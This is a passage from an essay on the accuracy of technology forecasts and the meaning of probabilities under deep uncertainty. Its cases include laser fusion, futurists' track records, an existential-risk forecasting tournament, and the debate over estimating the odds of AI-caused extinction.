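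Ignition came ten years and two months after the date promised in 2012, but anyone who concluded in 2013 that the approach would never work was also wrong. The 2016 reviewers did better than either, mainly because they put time limits on their doubts. They were right that ignition was not close. Their verdict that ignition within five years was "uncertain" is harder to judge, because it was compatible with any outcome. Ignition arrived about a year and a half after the five years ended.

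Which mistake one sees also depends on the goal. To deliver those 2.05 megajoules, the laser drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, almost a hundred times what the fusion released. The 2022 result was a late success for someone who had promised ignition, but it did little to settle whether someone who had promised a power station was right.

The mistaken forecast of ignition by 2012 is also a case of the model uncertainty that Ord and his co-authors describe. The simulations contained good physics and had been tested, but under conditions that differed from the ones that mattered. A critic could have put the chance of ignition by 2012 at 50% because the model might be wrong, without needing a rival theory of implosions.

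### Why a list of errors has no error rate

Counting the three dismissals and the missed fusion dates would not show which kind of error experts make more often, because we don't know how many forecasts each group came from.

Suppose experts have dismissed 10,000 proposed technologies. If 99% of the dismissals were correct, 100 were wrong. If only 1% were correct, 9,900 were wrong. A writer who wants four striking errors will find them in either case, so those errors tell us little about how often experts are right. *Failures in technology forecasting?* makes this point with the same two percentages. Four dismissals picked at random would be much more informative. The chance that all four are wrong is about 96% if experts are right 1% of the time, and one in 100 million if they are right 99% of the time.

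People also forget correct dismissals. When an expert says that a machine won't work and it doesn't, there is nothing to commemorate and no reason to quote him. People forget failed promises too, unless they were expensive. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all use cases from the same small set, which may mean that they read each other. The researcher thought it could also be weak evidence that clear examples are hard to find, but admitted to not having looked for them.

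Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, made the best defence of hand-picked cases in the comments. He argued that cases picked from a small enough set give a minimum rate. If there have been only 100 really important technologies, and two of them, nuclear weapons and aircraft, took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of such technologies have done so.

The argument works because it supplies the missing total. But Kokotajlo's 2% is the share of successful technologies that came as a surprise, and someone who hears an expert dismiss a technology needs to know how likely the dismissal is to be mistaken. If experts had dismissed 1,000 proposals and only these two had worked, the dismissals would have been right 99.8% of the time, even though both surprises would still have happened. For someone worried about a technology that could kill people, Kokotajlo's figure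 may still be more useful, since a single surprise could be deadly.

### Scoring a whole book

To measure how often experts are wrong, you have to choose a set of forecasts before looking at how they turned out. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener provided such a set in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they called "very likely" to arrive by the end of the century. Kahn had been a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation, before co-founding the Hudson Institute.

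Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with experience in science and industry to mark the whole list. Each judge worked independently and gave each forecast a mark from 1 to 5:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay", a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not yet".
4. "Oops", just wrong.
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

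A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. The judges gave good marks to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses of lasers. They gave their worst marks to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) thought the earlier scoring method reasonable and did not score the list again. He reported that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. He then asked whether that is a good result, which is hard to judge because nobody in 1967 had polled other experts on the same hundred items to provide a baseline. Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", are so vague that the judges could not agree on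 what would fulfil them. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although it is hard to read a list of very likely innovations as anything other than predictions.

A score of 45% would be respectable if Kahn and Wiener had given each item a 45% chance, but they were much more confident. They wrote that for every item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

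That sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, or that 90 to 95 of them each had a great likelihood, which might be as low as 65%. Muehlhauser resolved this using the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of 5 to 1 in favour are a probability of 83%. If the second list runs up to 83% and is less likely than the first, Kahn and Wiener must have given the items on the first list more than 83%. An outcome of 45% would then mean they were hugely overconfident. I find this persuasive, though it assumes that Kahn and Wiener, who wrote loosely elsewhere, had checked their two lists against each other.

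Albright grouped the forecasts into nine fields and found wide differences in accuracy between them, with computers and communication standing out. The economist John Kay, looking back at the same predictions, wrote that anyone in 1966 who had projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. He also notes that automated grocery shops are feasible but that people don't want them, so some forecasts were wrong about demand rather than engineering.

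The success of the computing forecasts fits what Farmer and Lafond found about measured trends. Engineers in 1967 had already seen several years of falling costs and growing component counts, but there was no such trend for human hibernation.

### Scoring the futurists

In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu chose the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists before looking at their record, then graded their predictions whose dates had passed. He graded them as written, so a prediction that came true ten years late counted as wrong.

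Luu could not score many of the forecasters, because some, such as John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, wrote too vaguely and others looked too far ahead. Among those he could score, Ray Kurzweil was right on 4 of 59 predictions (7%), Patrick Dixon on 10%, and the physicist Michio Kaku on 3% of those in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. Luu thinks these forecasters shared the habits of applying one or two big ideas to everything, extending exponential curves without asking what drove them, and never studying their own failures.

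Since nobody on the list had done well, Luu added some better forecasters from memory. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on nine predictions he made about computing in 2004. Internal memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s gave no dates to check, but Luu thought they described the internet's future uncannily well, which he credits to deep knowledge of the subject. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning 23 out of 23 bets, mostly against people who expected something dramatic.

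Luu warns that the people he remembered are not an independent sample. He chose them because their predictions were accurate, whereas he chose the futurists without regard to accuracy. People with equally deep knowledge but bad predictions would not have come to mind, except for the occasional famous one, such as Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who saw no chance that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

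Caplan's record also shows that we can't tell which forecaster knew more by comparing their accuracy rates, since one can score 100% by predicting that nothing unusual will happen and another 7% by predicting marvels. Kurzweil still gets no credit for difficulty, because according to Luu the predictions he got right were mostly safe ones, such as that the economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019.

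A forecaster's score can depend heavily on how the predictions are marked. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who works with Kurzweil, claimed that Kurzweil's predictions were 86% accurate, citing a Wikipedia list. Luu marked the same list and found 7% accuracy. Stuart Armstrong had volunteers rate 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy reported that 12% were true, added the "weakly true" ones, and called Kurzweil's overall record between mediocre and fine. Luu objects that the 12% is a share of all the ratings, although the volunteers chose which predictions to skip. If one averages the ratings for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 round to "true".

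Luu's arithmetic is right, but whether "weakly true" predictions should count as correct depends on what one wants to know. An investor who needs a product by a certain date should grade as strictly as Luu does. Kurzweil expected telephones to translate conversations in the early 2000s. They do now, so someone who wanted to know only whether they ever would might reasonably grade more generously.

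These studies also concern promoters, who made their names by expecting a lot, so their low scores are not evidence about people like Rutherford. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) offers a fairer comparison because it covers predictions by Americans of both kinds. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. General technical expertise improved accuracy only weakly at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not improve it at all. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

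Wise's finding on expertise conflicts with Luu's praise of deep knowledge. I trust Wise more on this point because he did not choose his forecasters for having been right, although the period he studied ended in 1940 and experts' advantage may have grown since. If his sample is fair, neither the doubters nor the enthusiasts should have been believed by default.

### A tournament on the end of the world

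People who made predictions in the past rarely gave probabilities, and nobody asked their opponents the same question. No scoring method can make up for that. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect probabilities from both sides in advance. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead, and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological weapons and other threats. From June to October they answered questions about the next few years, the coming decades and the year 2100.

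The organisers paid bonuses to encourage participants to change each other's minds. As the institute explains in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), these went to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and also accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. The organisers used other people's forecasts in place of the actual outcome because nobody could be paid after human extinction for having predicted it. There is some evidence that this method works. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) found that, on questions with a checkable answer, forecasters who had to predict other people's forecasts were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the answer itself.

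After four months of argument, hardly anyone had changed their forecasts. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The median chance of extinction caused by AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

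Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already think, especially when no result will prove them wrong. As evidence for this explanation, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

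Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had more ordinary explanations. One spent about ninety minutes on a single initial forecast, then waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by then. Another doubted that anyone changes their mind in a written comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, but only 9% of the superforecasters had. The 3% is therefore the median for the AI experts who joined, and AI researchers in general might give a different figure.

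The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of worried and sceptical forecasters, who looked for questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. The institute expected the answers to narrow the gap between the two sides, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about 1 point. The two sides disagreed less when asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm, so a good part of their disagreement was about when harm would come and what form it would take. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

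### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI: scores on competition mathematics problems (MATH), on multiple-choice exams in many subjects (MMLU) and on questions about long passages of text (QuALITY), and the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did better on all four than most participants had expected. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the institute's report, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

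| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent. All of them depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would get all four wrong. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they were as closely linked as possible, it would equal the chance of the least likely outcome, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The correct figure for each group lies between these extremes, and even the higher percentages are a poor result. In the participants' defence, they made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month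 before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much of it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, sixty times the actual amount.

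In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) also found. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

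Individual members of both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. The questions favored the simple rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. The rules also need past data, so their success is no help in making predictions about a technology that has none.

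The institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of experts about AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So experts still seem to be making the error they made in 2022. This gives forecasters a reason to raise expert estimates of AI benchmark scores. They have less reason to raise estimates of what AI will do outside the tests, and raising the hydrogen forecasts would have made them worse.

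The participants who forecast best in the short run did not agree about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of each long-term risk, so the results so far give little reason to prefer the 3% estimate of extinction to the 0.38% estimate, or the reverse. The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

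## Whether a probability means anything when the grounds are thin

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% differ by a factor of about eight, and perhaps neither figure means much. The economist Frank Knight addressed this difficulty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. Someone throwing a fair die can calculate the chance of a six. An insurer cannot calculate the chance that a building will burn down, but can count how many similar buildings have. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because too few decisions resemble his, so he has to estimate.

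Knight called the first two cases risk and the third uncertainty. A business can remove a risk, but not an uncertainty, by pooling many cases. A champagne producer doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share of them will, and can add the loss to the price. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when no well-grounded probability is available.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew a similar line. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and the weather is only moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or "the obsolescence of a new invention". An invention that nobody has made to work would surely belong on that list too.

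Knight and Keynes both qualified their views in ways their admirers sometimes leave out. Knight thought that no case is absolutely unique, so counting and estimating differ only in degree. He also noticed that the manufacturer judges how likely his own estimate is to be right, and that in a single decision he will act the same way whether he measured that likelihood or judged it by feel. Keynes thought that the need to act makes people behave as if they had calculated the probabilities.

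### What a choice reveals

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, or credences, and revise them as evidence comes in. Suppose someone offers you a ticket that pays $100 if Ching-Wu Chu's plan for a room-temperature superconductor works within twenty years, and nothing otherwise. If you would pay $8 for it but not $9, and you care only about the money, your credence is between 8% and 9%. You must either buy the ticket or leave it, even if you think nobody can know whether the plan will work. On this view, everyone has credences, including people who refuse to state them.

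Urn experiments made famous by the economist Daniel Ellsberg count against the idea that people's choices reveal their credences. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet that the next marble drawn is red than that it is blue, but they would also rather bet that it is not red than that it is not blue. If these choices revealed credences, the first would mean that people think red is more likely than blue, and the second would mean the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some later experiments found this pattern less often, and that people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

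Even when a choice reveals a person's credence, it doesn't show whether the person has a reason for it. Knight imagines two people betting on an urn of red and black balls. One knows only that both colours are present, and would have to bet as if the chances were even. The other knows that there are three red balls to every black one. Both can name a price for a bet on red, but only the second has a reason for that price. A critic who calls a forecast of 8% groundless means that the forecaster lacks such a reason, so replying that the forecaster must have some credence doesn't answer the criticism.

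### Stating a range

Some philosophers conclude that when evidence is thin, a person should hold a range of probabilities instead of one. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is one third, and the probability of blue is anything from 0 to two thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this state of mind to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion that the evidence does not rule out.

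A range is attractive because it distinguishes situations that would get the same single probability. If you have seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, you should give heads a probability of about 50%. You might also say 50% for a bent coin you know nothing else about. The range would be narrow for the first coin and could run from 0% to 100% for the second.

Bayesians can answer that new evidence changes the two 50% credences by different amounts. By Laplace's rule, one toss that lands heads raises the probability of heads for the unknown coin from 50% to 67%. The same result raises the probability to only 50.5% for the coin that has already landed heads fifty times in a hundred tosses. So a forecaster who gives a single number can also show how solid it is by saying how much a particular piece of news would change it.

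Ranges run into trouble when their owner has to choose. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, so suppose you settle on a range of 10% to 80%. You are now offered a bet in which you lose $10 if the next object is toothpaste and win $15 if it isn't. If the probability of toothpaste is p, your average gain is

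15 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 15 − 25p

At 10% the bet has an expected gain of $12.50, and at 80% it has an expected loss of $5. It breaks even at 60%, which is inside your range, so you can't use the range alone to decide whether to accept.

Either choice then seems reasonable, but Elga objects by adding a second bet, offered straight after the first, in which you win $15 if the object is toothpaste and lose $10 if it isn't. This bet breaks even at 40%, also inside your range, so you could reasonably refuse it too. But accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, which you give up by refusing both. You could avoid this by always betting as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of your range, but then you might as well have said 45% to begin with.

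The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets, and Elga admits that he has no further argument against someone who finds this tolerable. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with a range of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. For example, someone who knows in advance that both bets are coming could judge them together and see that taking both is better than taking neither. This doesn't settle whether to take the first bet on its own, because the evidence leaves that choice open.

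Having only a range of probabilities is a problem for a technical forecast less often than the philosophy suggests. A range leaves a decision unsettled only if the break-even probability falls inside it. A forecaster who puts an approach's chance of working between 0.1% and 2% can refuse a bet that needs a 30% chance to break even, without settling on a single number.

### Three ways to justify a number

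The best-known criticism of forecasts with thin grounds is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster can count similar cases, as car insurers do. Using a different set of past accidents might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, which is tolerable. For AI, people have used extinct animals, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents as the similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

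A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond. Estimates of the computing power that AGI would need, based on the human brain, rest on much weaker assumptions and do not address whether people could control it.

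The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's judgement. A forecaster may be unable to explain her number and still deserve trust because her earlier numbers were good. But judgements about AI vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower estimates from superforecasters. A good record in another field also may not carry over. If someone who had called several elections correctly predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't act on the prediction.

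Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probabilities of unique events to justify restricting people's freedom. They argue that a state in a liberal democracy owes people a justification for such restrictions that reasonable people could accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, or to companies and academics doing so.

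### A hundred million forecasts

Even a forecaster's record on other rare events may be useless. Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions, each with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he says 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and we want to know how many forecasts we would need to tell this from their scores.

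Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score on each question is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so the best possible score is 0 and worse scores are more negative. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.5%, and F says 0.5% while G says 1%. If the event does not happen, F scores ln 0.995, or about −0.005, and G scores ln 0.99, or about −0.010. If it does happen, G scores better. Averaged over both outcomes and over all events rarer than 1%, F's advantage is about 0.0025 a question. Only one question in a hundred is about an event that rare, and F and G follow the same rule on all the others, so F's advantage over the whole set is only about 0.000025 a question.

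Luck has a much larger effect. On an event with a true probability of 80%, either forecaster scores −0.22 if it happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). With a hundred million forecasts this is about 0.00003, roughly the size of F's advantage. They therefore estimate that telling the two apart takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each. On the same figures, being 95% sure that F comes out ahead would take closer to a billion. G's mistake has even less effect on the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so using that score would take about a trillion.

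The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion that nobody could ever detect G's mistake is too strong. The numbers get this large only if F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike on every question where they agreed, and about 110,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions concerned events rarer than 1%, about 1,100 would be enough.

A simpler check is to ignore the overall score and look only at the events that G put at 1%. If their true probability were one in a million, almost certainly none of 300 such events would happen. If it were 1%, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. A few hundred forecasts could therefore show that a forecaster overstates the probability of rare events, if someone can find enough rare events that are independent and resolve soon. There is no such set of events for human extinction, and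 a person who is well calibrated about dam failures might still be badly calibrated about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the logarithmic rule is asymmetric. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0 gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, whereas exaggerating a tiny risk barely worsens the score. A forecaster who is torn between one in a million and 1% does best to report the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one. Whether that forecast is inflated or correct depends on whether she had good reason to take the 1% seriously.

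### Ordinary technical bets

Most questions about whether an approach will work concern events less rare and less distant than extinction, so the argument about scoring mostly does not apply to them. Suppose an analyst gives each of thirty projects a 30% chance of success when the true chance is 10%. Her forecasts imply nine successes, but she will probably see about three. If 30% were right, there would be only a 3% chance of four or fewer successes. Thirty resolved forecasts would therefore usually be enough to show that she is too hopeful, though few people make that many comparable forecasts about new technologies and publish the results.

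Delay is still a problem, as it was with laser fusion. Intermediate results help if both sides agree beforehand on what they would show.

The objection that there are too few past cases and too little theory to support a probability is stronger the newer the approach is. It hardly affects a forecast about battery prices. But someone forecasting a superconductor that works by an unknown mechanism is nearly as badly off as someone predicting human extinction, although people would still be around to check the superconductor forecast if it came true.

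The argument about political legitimacy applies here only where public power or public money is involved. An investor who backs a strange approach with her own savings owes nobody an explanation, but a ministry owes people one if it wants to ban a technology and, to a lesser degree, if it wants to spend a billion on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of technical milestones, where forecasting skill can be measured, but warn that a milestone may be a poor measure of what people care about. Their example is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had together put the probability at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, but they thought exam results were poor evidence of whether AI will replace workers.

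### What the numbers add

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer language. Listeners understand such language very differently, as with Fermi's "remote possibility". Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Both statements depend on some idea of how large the risk is and what affects it. A reader of the original essay objected similarly that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

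Hickman also argues that numbers show what would change someone's mind. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance that a cyberattack carried out with AI will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the second sees an 80% chance. When such an attack happens, the first person raises her estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand, while the second moves only to 10.2%.

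The first person's numbers are inconsistent. If there is a 1% chance of the attack, and extinction would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk by that route alone is 1 in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. This helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and that an attack would make her "somewhat more worried".

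Her best evidence for accountability is a question that Metaculus opened in December 2021, on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% within days, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Over the same period, commentators published articles saying that Russia would not invade. It invaded on 24 February. Keynes thought the probability of a European war could not be calculated, and the forecasters had no formula for it either, but their estimates moved in the right direction and anyone can look them up. One success doesn't prove much, but the site asks hundreds of questions that resolve within a year or two, so its forecasters have a record. Hickman's argument is therefore strong for questions of that kind. For extinction, it shows that "10%" is clearer than "a serious risk", which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept without believing the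 10%.

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) accepts more of the original essay than one might expect from someone very worried about AI. She compares science to a court. Courts exclude hearsay because admitting it would lead them to convict too many innocent people, even though a rumour about where the defendant was may be good evidence. Science also has strict rules about what counts as evidence, so it often reaches the truth long after some individuals have. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the Earth, and Cotra estimates that scientific consensus took about another eighty years.

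A claim can therefore be reasonable to believe and still fall short of what a government should require before it acts. Cotra thinks this is true of the arguments about superintelligence. She disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but fears that governments with looser standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully. The example of Arrhenius was picked because he succeeded, which is a reason to have strict standards.

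The rules are slow, and Cotra thinks the delay could be fatal in the case of AI. In a randomised trial run by her colleagues at the research group METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they submitted because they did not want to risk having to work without AI. Cotra still hopes researchers can agree on enough in time to support serious technical standards.

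### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

People who reject every probability estimate often go on to act as if one of them were correct. Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten), and describes it as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing it in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023).

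Cowen wrote that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. In his view, extinction is one distant possibility among many and should not impress us much.

Alexander answers with the example of a starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what the aliens wanted. They might be scientists, missionaries or traders short of uranium, or they might all be dead. We could list a hundred possibilities, one of which is that they would kill everybody, but it would be silly to conclude that the danger is 1%. We could make the list longer or shorter at will, and we have no reason to think its items are equally likely.

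The criticism of this step is right for a further reason. Many different sequences of events could lead to extinction, as they could to survival, so extinction could be probable even if every detailed account of it is improbable.

But Alexander's summary leaves out much of what Cowen said. Cowen expected great disruption, supported work on making AI safe and had paid for some of it. His main reason for going ahead with AI was that the quiet period most Americans had lived through was ending whether or not anyone built it, so the choice was between an uncertain future with AI's benefits and an uncertain future without them. This argument doesn't assume that extinction is improbable just because nobody can predict it, but it does depend on some estimate of whether AI makes things better or worse on balance. Cowen gives one when he says that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. Someone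 who believes that nobody can predict the results of radical technologies can't justify that forecast either.

Sceptics about a new technology, such as a room-temperature superconductor, often assume that if nobody knows how to make it, it won't be made. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they infer that it may well happen because nobody can rule it out. "May well" suggests a probability worth planning around, say one in three, but something nobody can rule out could just as easily have a probability of one in a million.

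### Why ignorance is not 50%

Alexander makes a milder version of the enthusiasts' mistake at the end of the same post. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different number needs to justify it. This applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one.

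If we give every possibility an equal probability, the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we ask whether anyone will make a room-temperature superconductor at ordinary pressure by 2050, yes and no each get 50%. We could instead ask how the first one will be made: by preserving a high-pressure hydride, by altering a copper oxide, by some unknown mechanism, or not at all by that date. Each then gets 25%, so the chance that somebody makes one rises to 75%. A pessimist could list several reasons for failure and lower it to 20%. The estimate changes each time, though nobody has learned anything about superconductors. Alexander found the same fault in counting the aliens' possible motives.

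A similar problem arises with quantities, even when nobody disputes the list. Suppose all we know about a project is that it will take between one and nine years. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it will take five years or less. But we could also describe the project by its speed, as the share of the work completed each year, which is between 11% and 100%. Finishing within five years means a speed of at least 20%, and if every speed is equally likely, the chance of that is 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real case from climate science, where researchers can describe ice in clouds by how fast it falls or by how long it stays up. If they treat all values of one as equally likely, they are treating some values of the other as more likely than others.

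A range from 0 to 1 avoids this, because it stays the same however one divides the possibilities. Taken literally, though, it includes starting opinions that no amount of evidence would change, so a forecaster who held it could never learn anything. To learn, she has to exclude some opinions at the outset, and her ignorance gives her no basis for choosing which.

In some cases 50% is the right probability. Elga's example is whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. We have very little evidence about that particular number, but we know that odd and even totals are about equally common among numbers of that size. Knight said much the same of a coin, where we know there is no reason to expect heads, rather than simply not having found one. Nobody has equivalent knowledge about whether an untried technology will work.

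Even the 50% given to Alexander's question "are bloxors greeblic?" rests on the fact that the words mean nothing. Once a question means something, people bring general knowledge to it. If nobody has tested whether a drug cures cancer, Alexander suspects that it doesn't, because most drugs don't. In another of his examples, before anyone had studied whether the new coronavirus from Wuhan could spread between people, some doctors announced that there was no evidence that it could, and told everyone to relax. But plenty of viruses spread from person to person, which the doctors could have known without waiting for a study.

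## When a technical bet is a matter of faith

A physicist who says she has faith in Ching-Wu Chu's plan for a room-temperature superconductor could mean at least three things. She might be more confident that it will work than her evidence justifies, for instance 90% sure when the evidence supports 10%. She might trust Chu's group and rely on its judgement about materials she has never studied. Or she might have decided to spend five years on the plan before anyone knows whether it will work.

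Critics who accuse a technologist of faith usually mean that he believes more than his evidence supports, which is a mistake by definition. Trusting a research group is not necessarily a mistake, because the group may have a good record. Committing early is not necessarily a mistake either, even for someone who expects to fail.

### Clifford's rule and James's exception

In 1877, the British mathematician W. K. Clifford made the classic case against believing beyond the evidence. He imagined a shipowner who has reason to doubt that his ship is seaworthy but stifles his doubts and sends it out full of emigrants, who drown. Clifford then changed the ending so that the ship arrives safely, and judged the owner just as guilty, because he had no right to his confidence either way. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2022) quotes his conclusion that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and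 for anyone" to believe something without enough evidence. He seems to have counted as evidence any experience or argument that helps show whether a belief is true.

The rule allows people to try unproven ideas. According to the summary of a later edition of the essay (Clifford, 1999), Clifford accepted that people need working hypotheses and should test them against new evidence. An engineer may therefore build a prototype to find out whether it works, as long as she doesn't persuade herself beforehand that it will.

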